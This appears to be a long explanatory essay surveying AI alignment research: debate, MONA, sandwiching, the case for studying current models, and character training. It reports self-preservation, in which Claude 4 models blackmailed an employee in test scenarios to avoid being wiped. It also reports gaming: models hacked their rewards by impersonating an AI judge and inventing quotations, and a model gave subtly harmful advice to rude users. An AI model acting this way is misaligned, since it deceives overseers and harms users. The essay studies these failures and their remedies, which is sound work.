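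A successor, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026), has stronger guarantees. In its protocol, the second AI either shows that an argument is too delicate or picks one subclaim to dispute. It picks the subclaim at random, with probabilities that give it at least a 1 in ρ chance of choosing a false one whenever the original claim is false. If ρ is 4, it has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a lie after three rounds, and repeating the debate makes detection very likely. An exhaustive check of three rounds with 99 subclaims each would involve 970,299 questions. The guarantee holds for every individual question, and honesty is each AI's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it treats human judgement as a black box, so further progress will need assumptions about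 how people actually judge.

### Debates in front of real judges

Recent experiments suggest that people judge somewhat better after a debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve. But random guessing would score 50%, and about half the participants started with a mistaken belief about the general topic, so debate mostly brought a misinformed group to slightly better than chance. Weighted voting among several people reached 65.3%.

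The results were less consistent when AI models were the judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not statistically significant. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. The study tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. In three pairs, a critic helped the judge tell right answers from wrong ones, mainly by stopping it from accepting wrong ones. In these pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge checked less once it had a critique to read. Further rounds of argument produced no measurable improvement.

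Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. If the rule holds, its implications for debate's original purpose are mixed, because a future critic will probably be much better than its judge at spotting errors, but the judge may find the objections harder to check. Elasky and colleagues also cite a 2025 comparison by Engels and colleagues of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success in every game fell as the supervised system grew stronger.

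These experiments used debate only to evaluate answers. Google DeepMind's August 2026 experiment used it to train a model, which is closer to what debate's inventors intended. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its answers contained text impersonating the judge or another participant, and its accuracy was falling while its reward rose.

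In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned reward when the judge rejected the answer. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the known correct answers. Accuracy also did not collapse after the peak, which matters more than the two-point gain. On tasks without known answers, where labs would most want to use debate, developers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so they do not know when to stop training.

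The critic could fool the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words. When they deliberately weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the answer it was criticising. The theorems don't predict this, because they assume a reliable judge. A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) also improved accuracy, but its critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. Debate training is slower and more complicated than training without a critic, and nobody has yet shown that the benefit extends from mathematics to questions without a checkable answer.

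### What has reached production

Neither of the team's July 2026 posts reports using MONA or debate to train a released Gemini model. Farquhar and Shah expect to spend a growing share of their effort on putting research into practice, mainly on aligning current models and on controls that limit the damage a misaligned one could do. They list amplified oversight, which includes debate, under continuing research for very powerful systems. A method related to debate is already in use elsewhere, in large-scale training for mathematics by Shao and colleagues (2025), which Li and colleagues cite. In that training, one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

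ASAT's other future-focused work has had mixed success in this respect. Honeypot evaluations test models rather than train them, and Shah and Farquhar hope they will catch early schemers but doubt that they would catch very competent ones. The team has also argued that a model must reason in its chain of thought to complete sufficiently hard tasks, so the chain of thought should be informative in many of the most worrying cases. Monitoring has gone further. ASAT prioritized it a couple of years ago because it seemed likely to be needed soon, and has since worked with Google's security teams to build monitors into AI agents that the company uses internally.

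Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on current systems, whose mistakes people can still usually catch and correct, so its absence from production is not evidence that it has failed. But a useless method would also go unused, so a team cannot cite non-use as a sign that its method will be useful later. It is fairer to judge a method by whether the failure it targets already appears in some form, whether the method prevents it there, and whether its designers say when a lab should adopt it. MONA meets the first two criteria in small, purpose-built experiments. On the third, its designers say a lab may need it when even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and the lab does not trust its monitors to catch them all. Nobody has yet shown that MONA works well with an imperfect overseer on a large, realistic task.

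Use in production is becoming a reasonable test of debate. Labs already train models with AI judges, and the models learn to fool those judges, so debate addresses a present problem as well as a future one. If debate keeps working on harder tasks at an acceptable cost and labs still do not adopt it, that will count against the method.

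## The case for working on current systems

Today's models learn to fool the AI judges that train them, so even a researcher who worries only about future systems can have good reason to study present ones. Other researchers recommend the same work because current systems already do harm. People who worry about future systems may find Farquhar and Shah of Google DeepMind too pessimistic about how much of this work will carry over to those systems, at least for well-chosen projects. How much carries over is mostly irrelevant to people concerned with present harm.

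### Practising on GPT-3

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed that researchers practise on models that could already outdo some group of people at a particular task. Her main example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which seemed to know enough about symptoms and remedies to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit. But GPT-3 had learned to continue text, so it tended to answer as a random internet user might. The problem was how people who knew less about medicine than GPT-3 could get its best advice and know when they had succeeded.

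This is a small version of the problem that makes superhuman AI hard to oversee. Cotra limited the proposal to "fuzzy" tasks, for which nobody can write down a formula for success. Go does not qualify, because a program can learn from who won. Cotra also proposed that researchers keep a model at its existing size and look for methods that would work in any subject and on a model 10 or 100 times larger.

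In the closest work, a 2020 experiment, Stiennon and colleagues used people's ratings to train a language model to summarise Reddit posts. Its summaries were better than those the posts' authors had written, though people could still judge them. When they trained the model too hard to get high predicted ratings, its summaries became repetitive and offensive, so the researchers added a penalty for departing too far from the human examples.

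Cotra suggested going further by "sandwiching" a model between people who know less than it does and people who know more. Suppose the task is translation between English and French. People fluent in both languages train one version of the model. The researchers then try to train an equally good version using only people who speak just one of the languages and have a dictionary for the other. These people can have AI assistants explain difficult passages, or split the work into small pieces, but they can't ask the bilingual speakers for help.

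In a sandwiching experiment, one group of people trains the model and another checks it. The bilingual checkers can notice if the model has learned to fool its trainers. Kenton and colleagues' debate experiment had a similar design and used known answers to mathematics problems as the check.

The design needs a person or other source of information more reliable than the model. For a model that surpassed every expert, Cotra suggested using hindsight. Researchers could train one share-price model on analysts' feedback and another on actual prices over the following year, then compare them. She also expected that a method that had worked in several subjects and for people at several skill levels would probably keep working as models overtook the best experts.

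### MIRI's reply

Cotra showed a draft to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which strongly influenced the early field of AI safety. Yudkowsky was more favourable than she had expected. He agreed that it would be better to encounter serious problems while models were too weak to cause a catastrophe and researchers still had time to study them.

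Yudkowsky framed the problem differently. In his view, GPT-3 had medical knowledge somewhere in its weights, but nobody knew where it was or how to make the model apply it. Training on human ratings changes such a model's behavior without revealing how it works inside. He had more hope for research into models' inner workings, because he thought everyone would die if superhuman AI were still as opaque as GPT-3.

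Yudkowsky was most wary of Cotra's expectation that methods that worked in a sandwiching experiment would keep working. The experiment might succeed only because the model was too weak to understand its raters' psychology, or because the training put little pressure on it to find their blind spots. A much more capable AI might also change the world around it, so that the conditions of its training no longer held. Yudkowsky still saw value in the experiments, but he wanted researchers to list the conditions on which their success might depend. Listing them takes very little effort and would make it much easier to tell later whether a result should still hold.

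Hubinger objected to the emphasis on useful tasks. He argued that making GPT-3 good at medical advice would take a great deal of engineering specific to medicine, most of which would teach nothing about alignment. He preferred to ask researchers directly for models that give honest answers. Cotra replied that usefulness was only a test of whether someone had chosen a hard enough problem, and that a call for honesty would attract work on errors people can easily spot. Hubinger found this partly convincing but still expected "a lot of useless product engineering".

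The obvious gap in the proposal is the treacherous turn, in which a model behaves well until it is powerful enough to do something its developers would earlier have stopped. Cotra admitted that her projects were not designed to find this. She expected smaller, clumsier deceptions to appear first, which researchers could study, and she thought a significant share of the risk came from more ordinary failures. But researchers will get this early warning only if some models try deception before they are good at it.

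Cotra told Hubinger that she regarded the proposal as a strong baseline. Someone who believed they had a better idea, she said, should try it for at least a couple of years and return to the baseline if it was not going well. In 2021 she had the impression that Shah thought aligning these models was a reasonably good baseline, but that he had "privileged insight" that beat it. By Cotra's rule, Shah should have been asking by about 2023 whether his approach was still better than the baseline.

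### Findings that outlasted the models

Steinhardt argued in 2022 that many findings about current models still hold for later ones, even though his own examples of abilities that appear suddenly with scale might suggest otherwise. Researchers discovered adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a neural network fail, in 2013. Developers later began to pretrain networks on large datasets, and the networks gained the ability to pick up a task from a few examples. As far as Steinhardt knew, every neural network was still vulnerable to adversarial examples, and the main partial remedy for all of them was still to train on such inputs.

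His other historical example is data efficiency. From about 2016, papers showed that a pretrained network needed fewer examples to learn a new task, and that more and better pretraining data reduced the number further. If the trend continued, a network would eventually need only a handful of examples, which is what happened. Here the finding even pointed towards one of the surprises.

Steinhardt also predicted how networks behave in situations unlike their training data. On a scale from 0 for random behaviour to 10 for exactly what the designers intended, he put them at about 8, provided the training data were diverse and the network was already very accurate on familiar cases. A network trained only on American street signs might misread a French one, but it would probably ignore the text or treat the sign as a similar American one. If networks generalise in one of a few natural ways like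 this, then "do what people want" may be one of a small number of possibilities, and selecting it should take little extra information. Ratings of the model's answers can't provide that information, because a model that fools its raters gets the same ratings as one that does what people want. Steinhardt thought there was a good chance that better interpretability tools could provide it.

Steinhardt gives only two historical examples, and he chose them after seeing that they had lasted. One concerns a weakness and the other an ability. A weakness persists if nobody fixes it, but a safety method has to keep working as the model changes. His one example of a method that kept working is training on adversarial inputs, which is only a partial remedy.

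Steinhardt turned to biology for a longer record. In the last century, a group of researchers began studying phages, viruses that infect bacteria, although some colleagues doubted that anything so simple could explain complex organisms. Much of what they and later bacterial geneticists learned also applied to humans. Steinhardt acknowledged that all life shares an ancestry and neural networks don't, but he thought the success of the phage research had been far from obvious beforehand. A reader replied that these biologists already knew a lot about humans and could look for mechanisms that humans share. Aliens who had only ever seen *E. coli* might conclude that the intelligent beings on Earth reproduce by splitting in two. AI researchers are closer to the aliens' position, although they can test their guesses on each new generation of models.

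### A year at a time

Shah gave a more recent version of the case when Wiblin interviewed him on 4 December 2025. He believes in what he calls prosaic alignment research, in which researchers look at what is going wrong now, forecast a little about the next few models, perhaps a year ahead, and address the problems with fairly normal machine-learning research.

Shah leads a future-focused team, and he does not find the good behaviour of current models very reassuring. He told 80,000 Hours that the success of alignment methods so far "isn't really that much evidence" about the problems that first worried him. He trusts iteration instead. He thinks researchers can start early on many of the underlying problems, such as the difficulty of oversight and the need for interpretability. They can try something, see how it fails and improve it before the stakes are highest.

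Shah thinks abilities are predictable enough for this to work, but he is less confident about behaviour. A model's willingness to do bad things could change considerably from one version to the next, because small changes in post-training can have large effects. That is a reason to examine every new model instead of relying on a forecast. It also means that work on the character of one version may not carry over to the next.

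Prosaic research also has the advantage of closely resembling the research that makes AI more capable. Shah expects that AI systems that can speed up one will also speed up the other, as long as companies are willing to devote the computing power to safety. He considers it inefficient to prepare much for this in advance. If he is wrong about the resemblance, and some of the necessary safety work is more like philosophy, capabilities could advance faster than safety.

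AI systems may at some point become strong enough to take control, and researchers iterating on safety methods cannot test that transition in advance. Shah acknowledges that the methods must keep working through it, even if a model is waiting to make a treacherous turn. By July 2026, Shah and Farquhar thought progress on aligning current models had a good chance of carrying over to the models that will greatly accelerate AI research, because the two were probably similar enough.

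### Finding out sooner

All these proposals rely on feedback. An argument about an AI system that doesn't exist can be wrong for years before anything contradicts it, while an experiment can go wrong within days. Kenton and colleagues found in early runs that their critic would win by writing at length, which the theorems about debate had not predicted. Shah described a more mundane surprise, in which adding a dataset to post-training to make a model safer makes it worse at something apparently unrelated.

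Shah described a change of opinion that shows the limits of argument without experiment. Two or three years before the interview, people favored adding more alignment papers and essays to the pretraining data so that models would be better at helping with alignment research. By late 2025, opinion had largely reversed. The argument against adding these texts is that they might teach a model the persona of a malicious AI, which it could later adopt, and tell it about the safeguards it would need to evade. Shah used this example to explain why companies should avoid binding commitments, and he did not say what had changed people's minds. Both arguments sound reasonable, but neither gives the size of the effect it predicts. A lab could learn more by training one model with the texts and another without them.

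Experiments also make it easier for others to tell whether a researcher is making progress. Cotra thought that funders and reviewers would find experimental work easier to judge than conceptual research, and that newcomers would get better guidance. Evidence from real systems can also persuade sceptics. Google DeepMind used to survey its researchers about AI risk and ask what had changed their minds about safety. Shah recalled that, with perhaps one exception, they all named an improvement in AI capabilities, such as GPT-4.

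Testing an idea by argument can be faster than running an experiment. An older DeepMind job advertisement explained that its Alignment Team used conceptual arguments to check whether a technique could plausibly scale, which let the team "iterate much faster" but gave it less useful feedback. A colleague can find a flaw in an argument in an afternoon, whereas training a large model may take weeks. But if the colleague shares the author's mistaken assumption, neither may notice it, and an experiment is more likely to expose it.

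Testing a current model can give feedback about a failure only if that failure can occur in the model. This feedback is therefore most valuable for problems current models already have in some form, such as fooling a judge, and least valuable for a model that would deliberately wait before misbehaving. Steinhardt accepted that nobody could trust measurements of a deceptive AI much smarter than its examiners. He argued that researchers should use experiments to keep training from ever producing such a system, because once they had one it would be too late.

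Work that makes models more useful may also speed up AI development. Cotra estimated in 2021 that total AI spending was about 100 times the spending on the kind of research she was proposing. For this research to speed up AI by the same percentage as the research itself grew, each added dollar would have to attract about $100 of other investment. She thought this unlikely, but impressive demonstrations do attract investors, and the concern made her somewhat less enthusiastic.

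### Harm that has already arrived

The reason given so far for studying current models is that researchers can learn about later ones from them. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that safety research needs no such justification. They define AI safety as research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems, which includes harm from biased decisions and breaches of privacy as well as from large-scale terrorism aided by AI. The definition does exclude some research. Work on how to give justice to people whom AI has already harmed, for example, counts as AI safety only if it also aims to reduce harm.

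Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that many AI safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but that the field often operates with a narrower one, which covers only catastrophes caused by future systems. They ask which definition is better. The narrow one fits existing research badly, because interpretability and training on human feedback apply to ordinary harms as readily as to catastrophic ones. It also separates problems that have the same cause. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from in pretraining.

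Harding and Kirk-Giannini's main objection is practical. If a research community ranks projects by how much they would do to prevent future catastrophes, work on present harm automatically ends up near the bottom, before anyone has asked how much good it would do. Experiments on current models can still count as safety research, but only on the extra premise that present and future systems are similar enough for the lessons to carry over. If two papers described the same experiments, only the one that mentioned future systems would count. People who already accept the narrow definition are the most likely to mention future systems, so Harding and Kirk-Giannini regard the premise as a form of gatekeeping.

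Farquhar and Shah question this premise when they doubt that work on current systems will transfer to future ones. Their doubts remove much of the reason for present-system research if its only goal is to prevent future catastrophe. But if reducing present harm is also a goal, a fix that protects people for two years before becoming obsolete may still be worth making.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the broader definition would take resources away from preventing catastrophes only where other work would reduce harm more. They suspect that other work often would, but they offer no estimates. Their claim that ranking projects by merit would do the most to reduce harm is almost true by definition, as long as people can judge merit.

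Researchers can count the people whom a biased hiring program has wrongly rejected, and count again after changing the program. Nobody can do the same for a loss of control over AI, which is why Shah, Irpan and colleagues rejected "observe and mitigate" for the most severe harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that technical work is much easier to do, and to assess, on systems that exist. In an open competition for money and staff, work on measurable harms would therefore tend to win, even where other harms were worse.

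This is a good argument for setting aside some people and money for severe harms, as Google DeepMind does with ASAT, though it conflicts with Harding and Kirk-Giannini's recommendation against labs having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. But it doesn't justify leaving present harm out of AI safety, and it gives the people working on severe harms no reason to ignore what they could learn from current models.

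### The same model, different projects

Both sides could support a project to improve a model's health advice, but they would run it differently. Someone who wanted fewer people to get bad medical advice this year would hire the best doctors to train the model. Cotra's method keeps doctors out of the training and uses them only to check the result, because the purpose is to learn how people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. Her model might well be worse than one trained by doctors, but she would still have learned what she wanted to know.

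Cotra also considered whether researchers should concentrate on stopping models from lying or using racist slurs. She welcomed that work but found it somewhat less exciting, because it usually involves faults that people can already recognise, it had a larger academic field behind it than alignment did, and companies have to make their products fairly reliable before they can sell them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would judge the work by how much harm a slur does and how much of that harm the research would prevent, regardless of how easy the slur is to recognise. They would also count the environmental damage from training models and the treatment of the workers who label the data, which a test of relevance to future catastrophe would probably exclude.

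Jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, show how much the choice of test can matter. A year or two before Shah's interview, researchers were doing a lot of work on jailbreaks and took the results as a sign that companies were bad at aligning their models. Shah said Google DeepMind "hadn't even tried" to stop them, because the models were not yet capable enough for any misuse that particularly worried the company. It started work on defences once they were capable enough. A team following Harding and Kirk-Giannini would also have asked about lesser misuse, such as harassment, and might have started earlier.

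The two sides have little reason to disagree about some projects. Before each launch, Google DeepMind tests whether the model will help to write a suicide note or incite violence, and it stops the launch if the results are bad enough. These tests protect current users and also check for sudden changes in behaviour between versions, which worry Shah.

Elsewhere the two sides compete for the same opportunities. Google DeepMind has to produce a single set of weights for Gemini that meets perhaps a hundred requirements, from following instructions to speaking many languages, and a change that helps meet one can make it harder to meet another. Shah said the company could do many things to improve safety, but only a few at any one time.

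## An opportunity reached late: training the assistant's character

A lab can change the character a current model takes on, an opportunity Farquhar and Shah think their team probably reached late. The idea behind it is the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues. Anthropic already trains its released models with methods that fit this idea, and researchers elsewhere have tested similar methods on other models, with mixed results.

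### Training as evidence about a character

A base model learns to imitate many characters, including real people, fictional heroes and villains, and the AIs of science fiction. Marks and colleagues call these characters personas. A developer turns such a model into a chatbot by giving it a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and having it write the Assistant's lines. Before post-training, the Assistant's character isn't settled, so it might be helpful, rude or manipulative.

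According to the persona selection model, post-training narrows the possibilities by supplying evidence. Each training example pairs a prompt x with a response y. Characters who would say y in reply to x become more probable, and characters who would say something else become less so. This amounts to Bayes' rule for updating a belief:

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c) × P(y | x, c)

Here P(c) is the probability, before the example, that the Assistant is character c, P(y | x, c) is the probability that c would answer x with y, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The hypothesis is that the outcome of training resembles the result of this inference, although training makes many small adjustments to the weights and no step computes the formula.

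It offers an explanation for a result that surprised researchers in 2025. Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer simple programming requests with code containing security holes. In conversations unrelated to programming, the model then expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to general malice "emergent misalignment".

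Suppose a model starts out 95% sure that the Assistant is conscientious and 5% sure that it is malicious. A conscientious programmer would insert a security hole unasked 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. A single training example in which the Assistant does this raises the probability that it is malicious to about 72%, and a second raises it to over 99%. A malicious character would also give bad medical advice and talk of conquest, so the damage spreads beyond programming.

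The same arithmetic suggests a remedy, which is to have the user's prompt openly ask for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson on security. A conscientious programmer will then supply it about as readily as a malicious one, so the example no longer favours either character and the 5% stays near 5%. Two groups of researchers tried this in 2025 and called it inoculation prompting. They kept the faulty code and changed only the prompts, and the trained model did not become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

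Inoculation prompting is useful because developers cannot find every bad example or every flaw in a reward. In one experiment summarised on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, researchers trained a model on demonstrations of cheating on programming tests, with prompts that asked it to cheat, and the model did not learn to cheat.

### How strong the evidence is

Other results fit the same pattern. A model trained to use archaic bird names began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and said that the United States had 38 states. In a 2023 experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had never seen an example of this. Describing a character can therefore be enough to change how a model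 plays it.

There is also evidence from inside the networks. In versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a changed pattern of activity that they called a "toxic persona". The model behaved worse when they strengthened this pattern and better when they suppressed it. The pattern was also active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. The training that caused the misalignment seems to have brought out a kind of character the model had already learned.

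Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may make their hypothesis look stronger than it is. Patterns left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers may mostly find the old ones. The hypothesis is also hard to refute. Claude Haiku 4.5 once confirmed in its reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8, told the user that this was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Few people behave like that, but Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to play a coherent character and doing it badly. That may be right, but if playing a character badly can explain any behaviour that looks unlike a character, few observations could count against the hypothesis. Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant's character explains, a question that matters most for models stronger than today's.

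A better test is whether the hypothesis leads to training methods that work. Early in post-training, a model learns that the Assistant is an AI, and many of the AIs it has read about resemble HAL 9000 or the Terminator. Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about AIs that behave admirably to the training data. They think this matters most for traits that few fictional characters have, such as comfort with being switched off or working alongside many copies of oneself.

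### What went wrong with Claude 4

Anthropic tried such methods because one of its own models had failed. In 2025 its researchers placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some did plainly harmful things. In one scenario, an AI with access to a company's email learns that an employee is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless the employee cancelled the wipe. Anthropic calls this kind of behaviour by an AI acting on its own "agentic misalignment", and its newest models at the time, the Claude 4 family, showed it too.

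Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations. Anthropic's safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, or training for other abilities might have produced it as a side effect. Or the safety training might have left a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools, such as email. That had been enough while people mostly used Claude for conversation.

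Two observations support this diagnosis. Further reinforcement learning made the behaviour rarer, whereas it would have made it more common if the rewards were the cause. And in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go.

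The gap was also fairly easy to narrow. Kutasov and colleagues started from the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4 and ran reinforcement learning on ordinary harmful requests. In some of the exercises, they added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools that the model never needed. With these additions, the model's behaviour in the agentic dilemmas improved slightly but significantly faster than without them.

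### Reasons worked better than refusals

Kutasov and colleagues first tried the obvious remedy, training the model on scenarios like those used to test it. Three honeypot tests gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and on average it did so 22% of the time. They generated tens of thousands of such scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant had not misbehaved, a total of 30 million tokens (words and pieces of words). The average rate fell only to 15%.

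They then changed how the assistant in the transcripts explained itself. While generating the responses, they gave the model extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception, and deleted these instructions before training. The assistant still declined the bait and now discussed why taking it would be wrong. Training on the best set of these responses cut the rate to about 3%, and enlarging the set to about 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%.

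The persona selection model offers a reason for the difference. Many kinds of character might pass up a chance to sabotage a rival, including one that didn't notice the chance or feared being caught. Far fewer would explain that falsifying the records is dishonest and then raise the matter openly, so the explanation is stronger evidence of the Assistant's character than the refusal is. This account also fits another of their findings, that training on well-behaved responses reduced misalignment further when an instruction to be ruthless preceded them. A character who behaves well despite such an instruction is presumably a better one.

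In the most efficient data, the user faced the dilemma rather than the AI. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or getting around some form of oversight, and asked Claude for advice. Claude gave a thoughtful answer in line with its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the values and character it wants Claude to have. Training on 3 million tokens of this data worked as well on the three honeypots as training on the set of honeypot transcripts, which was 28 times larger. In the blackmail scenario, a model trained on this data went through its options and concluded that an AI willing to blackmail its operators was "exactly the kind of AI that *should* be shut down".

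The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it while referring to the relevant part of the constitution. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19%, which was 19 times higher than with it. A team that had tried the idea with mediocre answers could easily have concluded that it didn't work.

The advice also helped in situations unlike the test. The model trained on it did better than the models trained on honeypots on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Among Anthropic's released models, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were trained on the honeypot scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models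 differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, anyone who looked only at the blackmail test would have thought the problem was solved in Sonnet 4.5.

### Teaching the character through documents

Kutasov and colleagues also changed the model before it learned to chat. In synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), developers train a base model on AI-written texts that resemble its pretraining data. Some of these texts discussed Claude's constitution, and others were stories about AIs that followed it. Training on a large set of both lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures cover only the blackmail test, so they can't be compared with the 22% average across the three honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues do not name the model used in this experiment, though most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or the base models behind them.

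Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, in which the AI set boundaries or dealt calmly with criticism, and the narration described its thoughts. None was about blackmail. Adding about 12,000 such stories to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues thought stories about psychological health were important, but acknowledged that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work as well.

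The documents taught the facts of the constitution better than the same material presented as chats. However, the trained models gave somewhat different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?", so a model can evidently learn a lot about a character without fully becoming it. Claude Opus 4.5 still had this gap.

A lab will only use this training if the effect lasts through the reinforcement learning that follows. To test this, Kutasov and colleagues gave the same further training to four versions of a model in the class of Claude Haiku, the smallest in the range. Three of the four had already been trained on the constitution documents. Those three kept their advantage throughout, and their behaviour continued to improve. But this reinforcement learning used only exercises meant to make the model harmless, which are the least likely to undo the effect. Most of the pressure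 in a modern training run comes from tasks such as programming, where cheating can earn reward. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if the training rewards it.

Anthropic's released models provide some evidence on this point. The company has applied the methods to every model since Claude Opus 4.5, which went through full training and scored 0% on the agentic misalignment tests. Anthropic also improved its rewards and other training data over the same period, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gain came from the character training.

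### Do stories about AI shape AI?

Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher, had raised the underlying worry a year before in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), where he suggested that a model trained to predict essays about AIs with bad goals might adopt bad goals itself. He also told the news site Transformer, for *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that the danger was still "pretty hypothetical". The forecasting group AI Futures Project replied in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that one more story adds very little to the text that shapes a model. If the effect did turn out to matter, they wrote, companies could clean their training data without anyone having to stop writing about the risks.

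The argument in Shah's story, about whether to put alignment essays into pretraining data, was over the same question and could have gone on indefinitely without an experiment. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran one in *Alignment Pretraining*, first made public in December 2025. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different amounts of text about AI, then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned but useful for gaining power or avoiding shutdown.

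The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI lowered this to 31%. Adding documents about AIs that behave well, at about 1% of the training data, lowered it to 9%, while adding a similar amount of text about badly behaved AIs raised it only to 51%. On separate questions for which Tice and colleagues had written no matching documents, the good examples cut the rate from 40% to 6% and the bad examples made no difference. This is reassuring for people who write about AI risk, since the good examples had far more effect than the bad ones.

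The advantage persisted through supervised fine-tuning and further training on pairs of better and worse answers. When the prompt also told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of the base model's training worked nearly as well as spreading them throughout. Adding the documents also lowered average scores on standard tests of ability by two to four percentage points.

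But 45% is close to chance when there are two options, so the ordinary model may have had no preference for misalignment and simply not learned what a good AI would do. Tice and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, and their method failed to prevent emergent misalignment. After post-training, the model trained on extra stories about bad AIs also behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier to remove later, which a simple theory of role models would not predict.

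### Starting from the first word

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* that some benefits of this work depend on starting early in training. A team that missed one model may therefore be unable to catch up fully by adding documents at the end of training in the next update.

Minder and colleagues inserted short comments into about a tenth of the pretraining documents. In each comment, the future assistant reflects in the first person on the text so far, guided by a written constitution. The comments average 53 tokens and add about half a percent to the training data. They compared models trained on the comments from the beginning of pretraining with models trained on the same comments only in the last stage. The larger models had 3 billion parameters.

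Starting early made the models follow the constitution more closely and choose better in moral dilemmas they hadn't been trained on, such as whether an AI should report faked results in the trial of a life-saving drug. Starting late did not improve their choices in these dilemmas. The advantage of starting early grew from about 4 percentage points in the smaller models to 19 in the larger ones. But starting late was at least as good for resisting jailbreaks.

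The benefit in the dilemmas also required the post-training examples to be written in the same character as the comments, which Minder and colleagues call persona binding. In one check, they removed every post-training example that cited particular articles of the constitution. The model with an early start still cited those articles about a fifth as often as it otherwise would, whereas an ordinary model never cited them. This supports the claim that post-training draws on characters from pretraining. Minder and colleagues have not tested whether the binding survives reinforcement learning.

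Minder and colleagues disagree with Tice and colleagues about how well a late start works. One possible reason is that many of Tice's documents described situations very like the test questions, so the model had to generalise less. Both groups used models that are tiny by current standards, and Anthropic's larger models did improve when trained on documents after pretraining. But if Minder and colleagues are also right about large models, a team that starts late may have to wait for the next full pretraining run, which is far more expensive than a round of fine-tuning.

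### Learning from the wrong characters

In the persona selection model, training data serves as evidence about the Assistant. Cocola, McKinney, Mayne and colleagues (2026), in *Story Imprinting*, found that the Assistant also picks up habits from stories about other people. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about humans who give advice. In 100 of the stories, the adviser responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. The trained model did the same to rude users in 16% of conversations, on topics that did not appear in the stories. It never did so while the user stayed polite.

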